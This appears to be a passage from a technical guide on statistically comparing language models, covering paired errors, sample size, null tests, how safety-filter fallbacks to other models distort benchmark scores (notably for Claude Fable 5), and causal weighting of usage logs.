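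Kotawala applied this correction to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups. It increased the variance by a factor of 1.88 for the median pair of neighboring models, but by a factor of 31.5 for one pair, because their 6.6-point gap was concentrated in certain subjects. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 430 questions if they were independent, but 13,600 when they are clustered, more than the benchmark contains.

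Clustering by subject is right if the claim is about the many subjects that users ask about and the 14 subjects are a sample of them, because another sample might favor the other model. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, clustering overstates the error, because the subjects were not sampled.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few groups, and that a language-model test often draws its problems from only two to ten sources. With so few sources, adding prompts from new ones usually improves the estimate more than adding prompts from the existing ones.

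### How many prompts

Before running a comparison, the evaluator should check that it can detect a difference worth acting on. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a true difference of the chosen size will be significant at the 5% level. This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times the standard error, so

**n = 7.85 × variance of the differences / δ²,**

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The variance has to come from earlier results or a pilot. Miller's version of the formula splits it into ω² and σ², so that the evaluator can weigh the cost of more prompts against the cost of more answers.

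With a variance of 0.2275, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 714 prompts. The 500 prompts in the example give only a 65% chance of detecting that difference, and they give 80% power for a difference of about 6 points. If the variants disagreed on the same share of prompts, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 4,500 prompts, and a 1-point difference about 18,000.

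Many published rankings use fewer prompts than this. Kotawala (accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop) calls a comparison unresolved if it has too few prompts to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. He examined 40 comparisons among five small open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 11 were unresolved. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, and none of the 23 gaps above 5 points were. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbors were unresolved, or six when he clustered the questions by subject.

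The example is also unresolved by this criterion, even though its p-value is 0.02, because it has 500 prompts and would need 714. The criterion is stricter than significance because it requires an estimate of at least 2.8 standard errors, rather than 1.96. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair it adds no information to the p-value, and that an unresolved ranking may still be correct. But if the true difference is 5 points, a repeat with 500 prompts would fail to reach significance about a third of the time.

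A common shortcut for calculating the sample size is to take the output of a calculator meant for two separate groups and multiply it by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that this gives half the required number if the calculator's formula includes the variance of only one variant. In the example, such a formula gives 546 prompts and the shortcut reduces this to 357, but the right answer is 714. He reports that a standard textbook formula and two popular tools, G*Power and R's pwr package, lead to this error. An evaluator can check a calculator by entering pass rates of 75% and 80%. The calculator should return about 1,090 prompts per group, and multiplying that by one minus the correlation gives roughly the right number.

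Ignoring the pairing altogether errs in the other direction. Across Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula asked for a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one. (He attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired data.)

All these figures assume a single comparison planned in advance. An evaluator who tests the difference separately in 20 categories can expect about one to look significant by chance, even if the variants are equally good in all of them. Statistical corrections for this require stronger evidence from each comparison. When Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores for nine models and corrected for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant.

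Adding prompts until the result looks significant also produces false positives. The evaluator can fix the number of prompts beforehand or use a test that stays valid however often they check the results. Kotawala found that such a test required about 2.15 times as many prompts on MMLU-Pro.

### Comparing a variant with itself

A mistake in the pipeline can create a difference that the calculated error doesn't account for. Someone may have matched the answers to the wrong prompts, or the judge may favor whichever answer comes first. A null test can expose such problems and shows how large a difference noise alone produces. The evaluator sends every prompt to A twice, labels the second set of answers as B's, and runs the whole analysis. The true difference is zero, so the 95% interval should contain zero in about 19 of 20 tests.

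With the run-to-run variance of 0.08 assumed earlier, two runs of A would disagree on about 80 of the 500 prompts. The standard error of their difference would be 1.79 points, so one null test in 20 would show a gap of more than 3.5 points. This standard error is smaller than the paired error of 2.13 points because d(p) is zero on every prompt when A is compared with itself. The null test therefore measures noise from the answers and the judging, but not from the choice of prompts. A difference well beyond what null tests produce is evidence that the variants differ on these prompts, but a claim about the target population still requires the paired standard error.

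*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this test to check whether inference optimizations make a model's answers worse. The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 220 prompts twice, and each optimized version answered them once. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 without knowing which version had produced it. For each prompt, Kaplan compared the optimized version's rating with the average of the unmodified model's two ratings, which halves the noise variance from the unmodified model's side of the comparison.

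In the null test, the two sets of unmodified answers differed by −0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08). By contrast, storing the model's weights at 3 bits of precision instead of 16 lowered scores by 0.70 points. The difference between two answers from the same model had a standard deviation of 0.94 points per prompt, but the judge's inconsistency when rating the same text twice was only 0.26 points per rating. This inconsistency accounted for 8% of the variance in a paired score, and for 12% when Kaplan repeated the study on a Llama model. Adding prompts would therefore narrow the intervals much more than using a more consistent judge.

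Kaplan added a second null test, using speculative decoding, to look for software bugs. In speculative decoding, a cheaper model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output provably has the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding. During development, this test exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. In the final runs, the difference was +0.05 on Qwen but −0.14 on Llama (interval −0.27 to −0.01). An interval will sometimes exclude zero by chance, but the Llama deficit was concentrated on hard problems, where the answers had also become longer. Kaplan could not determine the cause.

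A non-significant difference does not show that two variants are equally good, since the comparison may be too small to detect a difference. To test for equivalence, Kaplan chose 0.3 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter and required the 90% interval to lie within ±0.3 points. The 4-bit version of Qwen met this standard, with a difference of +0.01 points.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the method to measure how fine-tuning changes behavior, such as whether a model turns down resources it does not need. He ran the null test on 40 model configurations, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Because the six wordings of a question form a group,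 he computed the intervals by resampling whole questions. The smallest change he could detect with 80% power was about 3 points when the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers were more mixed.

A null test run in one session can miss variation between sessions. In the same study, readings of the unmodified model on different servers differed by up to about 3 points, so Kaplan discounted differences of that size between models that had run on different servers. A null test also cannot show whether the judge makes more mistakes on B's answers than on A's, because it contains none of B's answers.

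### What the interval leaves out

The standard error covers variation that averages out over many prompts. The evaluator usually chooses the judge and the harness only once, and these choices affect every prompt, so adding prompts does not reduce their effect. In Messing's analyses of safety ratings and political annotations, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than errors that included such choices. He also ran a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. He scored the answers with model judges and used the average over several judges and instructions as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions should have contained this value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time. Coverage was higher with 100 matches because the intervals around the one judge's result were wider.

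A paired difference cancels whatever a choice such as the harness adds to both variants' scores, but not what it adds to only one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing estimates that changing the harness changes a model's score by about 3.5 points, apart from any change common to all models. If this held for A and B, the difference between them would typically change by about 5 points from one harness to another. The interval in the 500-prompt example would then run from −5.6 to 15.6 for a claim about harnesses in general. The original interval of 0.8 to 9.2 is valid for a claim about the harness the evaluator used.

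The interval also leaves out selection bias, which does not shrink as the test set grows. If the target average were 1.8 points but a surplus of difficult prompts had raised the paired average to 5, the interval from 500 prompts, 0.8 to 9.2, would still happen to contain 1.8. With 50,000 prompts selected the same way, the interval would be 4.6 to 5.4, which excludes 1.8.

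## When a safety filter sends some prompts to another model

A paired comparison relies on A's answers coming from A and B's from B, but a safety filter can change which model answers. When the filter flags a request as too risky for the requested model, the provider may refuse it or pass it to a less capable model. Passing the request on is called a fallback, and it puts one model's answers into another model's score. Filters flag requests by their content, so the replaced answers cluster in certain subjects, such as biology.

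### Claude Fable 5 and its scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the public could not use, plus safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model through its outputs). Smaller AI systems called classifiers flagged risky requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code. The article also reports that customers who reached Fable through the API, the interface for programs, got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

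Evaluators handled this differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) enabled the fallback and recorded it on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks. Fable's index score of 64.9, the highest at the time, therefore includes some of Opus 4.8's answers.

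Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, including 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the Batch article, Fable's score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. If both figures come from the same run, the 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable must then have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, since it answered the other 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, which neither published score gives, would be between 89% and 100%.

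In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) used the API without a fallback. Fable refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, a medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. The API responses listed Fable as the model for all 1,945 refused items in the study. This is probably consistent with Anthropic's account of a fallback to Opus 4.8, because API customers have to switch the fallback on, though the paper treats it as a conflict.

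### Three questions with different answers

A score for a filtered model can describe one of three things, and the scores can differ widely. It can describe the served system, meaning whatever a customer gets, including any fallback. It can describe the unfiltered model, which interests researchers tracking capabilities. Or it can describe the model only on prompts that the filter does not flag.

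Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to work out all three for Fable's successor, which Anthropic released on September 1. On SRE Bench, fallback models assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 passes), or 10.69% (28 passes) with the assisted tasks counted as failures.

| Question | Tasks that count | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the served system? | All 262, whichever model answered | 22.9% |
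| How good is the unfiltered model? | All 262, if Fable 5.1 had answered every one | Between 10.7% and 85.1% |
| How good is the model on unflagged tasks? | The 67 that Fable 5.1 completed alone | 41.8% |

The 10.69% score is accurate for an API customer who has not switched on the fallback, because that customer gets nothing on a flagged task. It is only a lower limit on the model's ability.

An evaluator has to decide which question to answer before deciding how to score a refusal. Someone choosing a product to buy needs the served system's score on prompts like their own. But fallback answers can't show whether a new training method improved a model, because a different model wrote them.

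### A shared fallback dilutes the difference

Let B be a filtered model, f the share of prompts that the filter flags, and C the fallback model. If A has no filter, then

served difference = (1 − f) × (B − A on unflagged prompts) + f × (C − A on flagged prompts).

When A is itself the fallback model, the last bracket compares a model with itself. Its expected value is zero, which leaves

**served difference = (1 − f) × difference on unflagged prompts.**

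Suppose an evaluator compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, and a safety filter sends Fable 5's flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then answers those prompts in both sets of results, so the more prompts the filter flags, the more alike the two variants look. If one variant leads by 10 points on unflagged prompts and the filter flags half the test, the measured lead is 5 points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis scored Fable at 53%, a little over 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback on 9% of questions. A 7-point lead across all questions corresponds to a 7.7-point lead on the unflagged ones, so fallback dilutes the lead only slightly. On GPQA Diamond, Fable refused around 40% of the questions, so its lead over Opus 4.8 with fallback would be only about 60% of its lead on the questions it answered.

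The same dilution occurs when both variants have filters and a flagged prompt goes to the same fallback model whichever variant received it. Flagged prompts then contribute about zero to the average difference, regardless of the quality of A and B. They still add noise because two runs of the fallback model can differ, as in a null test. An evaluator who wants the difference on unflagged prompts should therefore average over those prompts rather than divide the served difference by 1 − f.

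If A comes from another developer, the last bracket is the fallback model's lead over A, which can be positive or negative. A comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 is then partly a comparison of Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5.

All this assumes that the fallback model starts from the original prompt and works as it would have alone. In a long agent task, however, the switch can happen partway through, and the fallback model then continues from whatever Fable has done, good or bad.

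### The figures from Agents' Last Exam

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks such as building a financial workbook, Fable 5's safeguards switched some tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. The Batch article reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on the diverted tasks. It compares the 22.8% with a pass rate of 15.8% for Opus 4.8, which suggests that Fable 5 leads by 7 points on unflagged tasks.

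The two rates come from different sets of tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives Opus 4.8's pass rate on all 152 distinct public tasks as 15.8%. On the same tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0%, fallback included, and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. The article's figure for GPT-5.5 on the tasks that Fable completed alone is 23.8%, so someone seems to have rescored GPT-5.5 on the smaller set. The article's figure for Opus 4.8 is the same as the paper's figure for the full set.

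In the like-for-like comparison, the served system leads by 6.2 points, 22.0% to 15.8%. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error is about as large as one model's own standard error, which makes it about 3.4 points here. With that error, the 95% interval for the lead just includes zero.

The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, which does not fit the other figures. The composite score should be the average of 22.8% and 17.6%, weighted by the shares of tasks. With 35% diverted it would be

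0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%,

not 22.0%. A composite of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%, and rounding in the published figures could move that only to between 13% and 18%. The 35% must therefore count something other than the tasks behind the 17.6%. It may include tasks on which Fable hit a refusal but still finished alone, or it may count attempts rather than tasks. Sun and colleagues' main results do not separate the diverted tasks, so they cannot settle the matter.

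Whether we can conclude that Fable led on unflagged tasks depends on whether 15% or 35% of tasks were diverted. If 15% were diverted, Opus 4.8 could have passed at most 18.7% of the unflagged tasks, even if all its passes were on those tasks, so Fable would lead by at least 4.1 points. If 35% were diverted, Opus 4.8 could have passed up to 24.3% of them, which would put it ahead of Fable.

More likely, Opus 4.8 alone would have passed about 17.6% of the diverted tasks, as it did after taking over from Fable. Its rate on the other tasks would then be 15.5% with the smaller share and 14.8% with the larger, so the mismatched comparison probably understates Fable's lead slightly. The task-level results would allow a direct count instead of this guess. The current version of the test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 public tasks, so its leaderboard cannot be compared with the June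 figures.

### Worst-case bounds for the unfiltered model

Only the developer, or an evaluator to whom it gives access, can run the unfiltered model. Everyone else is missing its scores on the flagged prompts, but a missing pass/fail score can only be 0 or 1. Let p be the share of all prompts that the model answered itself and passed. If it would have failed every flagged prompt, its overall rate is p. If it would have passed them all, the rate is p + f. So

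**p ≤ unfiltered pass rate ≤ p + f.**

Subtracting A's pass rate on all the prompts gives bounds on the difference. The results of Okonkwo and colleagues show how informative these bounds can be. PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, and MedXpertQA contains specialist exam questions.

| | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, unfiltered | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 minus Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
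| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% to 97.1% | 95.0% | −15.3 to +2.1 points |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% to 85.0% | 75.2% | −10.2 to +9.8 points |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 12.4% | 57.7% to 70.1% | 52.7% | +5.0 to +17.4 points |

On MedXpertQA, Fable leads even if it would have failed every question it refused. On the other two tests, we can't tell from the data which model is better. These ranges ignore Opus 4.8's refusals, which were up to 0.4% of the questions and would lower the bottom of each range by up to 0.4 points. The ranges also ignore sampling error, but the standard error on MedXpertQA is about 1 point, so the lower bound there stays above zero after subtracting two standard errors.

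The width of the bounds equals the share of flagged prompts. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 and recorded fallback to another model on 23 of 267 tasks, so the success rate without the filter lies between 79.0% and 87.6%. On RareBench, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, so the bounds are too wide to be useful, running from almost 0 to almost 100%.

An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming that the unfiltered model is at least as good as its fallback on flagged prompts. The served score then becomes the lower bound, which rises from 10.7% to 22.9% for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench. The assumption is reasonable where the developer chose the fallback because it is weaker in the flagged subject, as Anthropic says it did for biology.

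On tasks like those in GDPval-AA, however, a fallback to Opus 5 could raise Fable 5's score. After Opus 5 came out in July, Artificial Analysis rated it more than 100 Elo points above Fable 5 on the second version of that benchmark. Elo ratings are computed from head-to-head comparisons.

Assuming that the model would do as well on flagged prompts as on the others gives a single number, but the assumption is much stronger. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable refused came from Step 1, the part of the US medical licensing exam on basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. Its accuracy on the answered questions is therefore not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the refused ones.

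### When flagged prompts can be dropped

An evaluator who wants to compare the variants only on unflagged prompts can drop the flagged ones, but has to drop them for both variants. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable's MedQA accuracy rises from 79.7% to 96.6% when its refusals are excluded, and conclude that it matches or exceeds the other models. But the 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions Fable answered, while Opus 4.8's 95.0% covers all 1,273.

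The paper also reports that Fable missed 258 MedQA questions, counting refusals, and that all three of the other models answered 215 of these correctly. Only 36 of Fable's misses were wrong answers, so Opus 4.8 was right on at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable refused. Subtracting these from its total leaves Opus 4.8 with between 987 and 1,030 correct answers on the 1,051 questions that Fable answered, or 93.9% to 98.0%. Fable's 96.6% lies inside this range, so the published figures do not show which model was more accurate on the same questions. To find out, one would need to count Opus 4.8's correct answers on those 1,051 questions.

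If the flag depends only on the prompt, it is valid to drop the flagged prompts for both variants. The set of unflagged prompts is then fixed before either variant answers, so the paired average estimates E[d] over that set without prompt confounding. Any claim must specify that set. For example, "B is 3 points better on medical questions" becomes "B is 3 points better on the medical questions that the July filter let through." The result does not extend to flagged prompts, because their inclusion probability is zero.

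The filter does not have to flag the same prompt every time. If it flags a borderline prompt on half its runs, for reasons unrelated to what the model writes, that prompt enters the comparison half as often. It therefore carries less weight, but each comparison on it is still fair.

The evaluator needs the flag for each prompt because the topic does not reliably predict it. RareBench includes three cases of Marfan syndrome from the same source, and Fable answered two and refused one. The Batch article notes that in Claude Code, a fallback appeared as a separate event in the log and not in the text of the answer. A script that saves only the answers would miss it.

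### Flags that depend on the variant

Some flagged prompts did reach Fable, although the Batch article says that none did. Fable refused 305 questions on the text part of MedXpertQA. For 266 of them, the response contained no text, which suggests a block before the model began to answer. The other 39 responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the block came after Fable had started writing.

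Late flags like these are common in agent tasks. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median late refusal, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of late refusals, it had opened a type of file that holds biological data.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how this can happen with two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including the user's message, files and web search results. If B opens a file that A ignores, the classifiers may flag only B's run, even though both variants received the same prompt.

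Dropping prompts after such a flag biases the comparison, because whether a prompt stays in the set depends on B's response. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each has a 60% chance of answering any of 1,000 biology questions correctly. Correct answers contain more sensitive detail, so a filter on B's output blocks 40% of them and none of the wrong ones. This removes 240 of B's 600 correct answers, leaving 360 correct out of 760, or 47.4%. A still averages 60% on the same 760 questions, so B appears 12.6 points worse even though the models are equally good.

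The bias can also go the other way. In a long task, a run that goes wrong may open more files and trigger more flags. If the filter blocked 40% of B's failures and none of its successes, B would have 600 passes in its 840 remaining runs, or 71.4%, and appear 11.4 points better than A. Dropping the prompts on which either variant triggered a flag doesn't solve the problem in general, because the filter may remove different proportions of A's and B's successes.

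Repeated runs of the same prompt help show whether a flag depends only on the prompt or also on the variant. A flag that depends only on the prompt should appear before any output and at about the same rate for both variants, provided the same filter screens them. A flag that varies with the content of B's answers, or with the files B opens, depends on the variant. The evaluator should log the number of tokens and tool calls before each block, and compare B's partial work on blocked runs with its work on completed runs.

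We can then remove prompts flagged early from the population and treat those flagged late as missing results, to which the worst-case bounds apply. On MedXpertQA, removing the 266 questions with no text leaves 2,184. Fable answered about 1,414 correctly, and 39 have unknown results, so its accuracy on this population is between 64.7% and 66.5%. The comparison still needs Opus 4.8's score on the same 2,184 questions. The bounds are only 1.8 points apart because late flags were rare on this test, but they would be much wider on LatchBio's.

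None of this is a problem when the evaluator is measuring the served system. Flags that depend on the variant are part of what the customer gets, so the evaluator keeps every prompt and scores whatever comes back.

### Retuning the filter changes the score

Developers can change a filter without changing the model or its name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and restored public API access on July 1, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before the withdrawal and after the return. Anthropic had added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, Fable's pass rate fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. On the test's debugging tasks, it fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional services work, it barely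 changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. Fable's lead over Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. By the dilution formula, if the lead had been similar on every task, Opus 4.8 would have had to take over about half of the tasks that Fable used to do. Mercor does not report the actual share. A smaller share would be enough if Fable's lead had been largest on the diverted tasks, or if switching models halfway through made tasks fail.

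Anthropic then changed the biology filter in the opposite direction, so that it sent fewer requests to the fallback model, which by then was Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) explains that the company had launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked while it worked on a more precise classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model.

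A change of this size can look like progress in the model. Suppose the filter flags 40% of a biology test, Fable passes 80% of any group of questions, and the fallback model passes 60%. The served score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60, or 72%. If the flagged share falls by 85%, to 6%, the served score rises to 78.8%. If the fallback is also replaced with a model that passes 75%, the score rises to 79.7%, even though Fable itself has not improved. The effect on a given test could be larger or smaller, because Anthropic's 85% figure describes traffic in its products, and a benchmark contains a different mix of questions.

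Dropping the flagged prompts does not make scores from different dates comparable either. The August filter lets through questions that the June filter blocked, so the set of unflagged prompts is different. Okonkwo and colleagues published their refusal rates in July, before the filter changed, so those rates no longer apply to Fable.

To fix this, the evaluator should run both variants again in the same period and log every flag. If only old results exist for one variant, the evaluator can compare the two on prompts that neither version of the filter flagged, as long as the flags depend only on the prompt. The evaluator should report with the scores the dates, the fallback model and the share of flagged prompts.

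The share of work handled by fallback models also needs a consistent unit. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models served about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index, but its June figure for Fable 5 was about 8% of tasks. A fallback on one step of a long task can affect the whole task while producing few of its tokens, so the two figures do not show that fallbacks became half as common.

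All of these methods rely on a visible flag, and Anthropic briefly planned a safeguard without one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's original description of the safeguards against using Fable to develop frontier language models. These safeguards would have made the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a benchmark of language-model development could have triggered them far more often. An evaluator could not have dropped the affected prompts or computed bounds, because nothing would have marked them. Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours and revised its system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead.

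### Fallbacks in October 2026

Fallbacks are no longer specific to the Fable models. Anthropic lists these for its two most recent Opus models:

| Flagged subject | Request to Opus 5 | Request to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback to another model | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier language-model development | No fallback to another model | Opus 5 answers |
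| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Fallbacks dilute the measured difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 in every subject that has them. If both requests on a cybersecurity prompt trigger a flag, Opus 4.8 answers both. If a biology prompt triggers Opus 5.5's filter, Opus 5 answers for both variants. A small measured difference on a biology test may mean that the models are equally good, or that Opus 5 answered most of the questions for both variants.

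Results can also depend on whether the prompts are sent through an app or the API. In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching is on by default, and after a switch the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. One flagged prompt could therefore send later test prompts in the same conversation to the fallback model, so each prompt needs a new conversation. Through the API, a flagged request returns a normal response code with a stop reason, so a script that checks only for errors may record an empty answer as a wrong one.

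Anthropic also says it is working to factor "account trust signals" into its safeguards, so they may flag a prompt from one account but not from another. Sending both variants' requests from one account keeps this difference out of the comparison.

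## When the data are usage logs and users or routers chose the model

A usage log contains one answer per prompt, from whichever model a user or router chose. The evaluator can't observe how the two models differ on the same prompt, so they have to estimate that difference by comparing answers to different prompts.

If the prompts are on file and a judge can score new answers, the evaluator can avoid this problem by running both variants on a random sample of logged prompts, regardless of which model answered them originally. This is usually better than trying to solve the problem. The evaluator has to work with the log if the provider has retired A, or if the score is something only the original user could supply, such as a rating or a decision to accept a code change.

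### Weighting by the chance of assignment

Each prompt in the log had some chance of going to A and some chance of going to B. Inverse-probability weighting divides each score by the chance that the prompt went to the variant that answered it:

**A's weighted average = (1/N) × sum over A's answers of (score / chance of going to A),**

where N is the number of prompts in the whole log. B's average uses the chance of going to B. This is the same idea as weighting by 1/w(p) to correct a lopsided test set, but here the probability concerns which variant answered.

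In the easy/hard example, the router sent A 80% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Answers | Chance of this variant | Weight | Passes | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 800 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 720 | 900 |
| A, hard | 200 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| B, easy | 200 | 0.2 | 5 | 190 | 950 |
| B, hard | 800 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 480 | 600 |

After weighting, A passes 1,400 of 2,000 prompts, or 70%, and B passes 1,550, or 77.5%. These are the rates each variant would get if it answered every prompt. B trailed by 15 points in the raw log and now leads by 7.5. Each hard prompt that A answered counts five times because it represents itself and four others that went to B. The weighting works if A's hard prompts resemble the hard prompts that went to B.

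The best source for the chances is the router, if it chooses with known probabilities and records them. Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate them from the shares in each category, as here, or with a statistical model that predicts the choice from the prompt.

Weighting reduces precision. The standard error of the 7.5-point difference is about 2.2 points, even if we know every prompt's grade. Running both variants on 1,000 prompts drawn at random would take the same number of answers and give a standard error of 1.8 points or less.

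### Prompts that one variant never gets

Suppose the router had sent all 1,000 hard prompts to B. A would then have had zero chance of getting a hard prompt, and the log would contain no answers from A to hard prompts that we could weight. The log would violate overlap, the condition that every kind of prompt in the target population has some chance of going to each variant.

Software may not report an error. Many programs divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, and they would put A at 90%, its pass rate on easy prompts. B's 77.5% would then look 12.5 points worse. An easy check is to add up each variant's weights, which should total close to the number of prompts in the log. Here A's weights total only 1,000, but the log has 2,000 prompts.

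The log still shows that B leads by 5 points on easy prompts. For the full population, the worst-case bounds used earlier for flagged prompts put A's pass rate between 45% and 95%, so B could be from 17.5 points behind to 32.5 points ahead. The evaluator can limit the claim to easy prompts or ask the company to send A some hard ones.

The weighted estimate may be too noisy if A received only a few hard prompts. If the router had sent A just ten, each would have a weight of 100, and the standard error of A's pass rate would be 16 points on hard prompts and 8 points overall. Capping the weights reduces this noise but brings back some of the confounding.

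### When the log leaves out a cause of the choice

If the log in the example did not record difficulty, the evaluator would see only that half of all prompts went to each variant. Every answer would get a weight of 2. The weighted averages would be 82% and 67%, the same misleading figures as in the raw log, and nothing in the calculation would show that they were misleading.

When users choose the model themselves, something about the user may affect both the choice and the rating, and it may not be visible in the prompt, as difficulty is in principle. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries more favorably.

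Suppose A and B write equally good answers, and users mark each answer as approved or not. Half of the users are lenient and approve 90% of answers from either variant. The other half are strict and approve 50%. Lenient users choose A 80% of the time, and strict users choose it 20% of the time. A's approval rate in the log is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82%, while B's is 58%. Each would get 70% if everyone used it. Because the two groups send the same prompts, weighting by prompt does not reduce this 24-point gap.

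If the log identifies users, the evaluator can compare ratings that the same person gave to A and B. This removes stable differences between users, such as leniency, but it covers only people who used both variants, and it doesn't help if a user switches to B whenever a task is hard. The evaluator can also check a period when everyone had the same model. If the people who later chose A already gave higher ratings during that period, the later gap is at least partly due to differences between users.

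Most users never rate anything, which adds another source of selection. Frauen and colleagues list selectively observed outcomes as one reason an effect may not be recoverable from logs. If satisfied users of A leave ratings and satisfied users of B don't, weighting for the choice of model will not correct the comparison.

### What causal routing research offers

Router developers also have to learn from logs, because running every model on every query is expensive and the results go out of date as new models appear. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router on logs that contain only the outcome from the model that answered. The router learns to minimize regret, which is the value of the best model's answer minus the value of the chosen model's answer, averaged over queries. Value is quality minus a penalty for cost.

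To fill in the missing outcomes, they use a doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with prediction. For a given variant and prompt,

**estimate = predicted score + (actual score − predicted score) / chance of this variant,**

where the second term applies only if the variant answered that prompt. Averaging the estimates over all the prompts in the log gives the variant's overall score.

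The method gets its name because it tolerates an error in either of its two ingredients. Suppose the evaluator knows the router's chances but has a poor prediction model that predicts an 80% pass rate for A on every prompt. A passes 10 points more often than predicted on easy prompts and 30 points less often on hard ones. After weighting, the corrections average −10 points, so the estimate falls from 80% to the correct 70%. If instead the predictions are right (90% on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones) but the chances are wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 70%. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong.

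None of this removes bias from hidden causes. Tsiourvas and colleagues assume that, among queries with the same recorded features, the choice of model is unrelated to how well each model would perform. They also assume overlap. The recorded features are typically an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the query's text.

If an automatic router reads only the prompt, the first assumption is easy to satisfy, because the full prompt contains everything the router used. But if the router follows a fixed rule, each exact prompt always goes to the same model, so there is no overlap. Describing prompts more coarsely restores overlap, because similar prompts may go to different models, but the description might then omit something that affected the choice. In the easy/hard example, weighting by grade works only if nothing else the router used affects the score.

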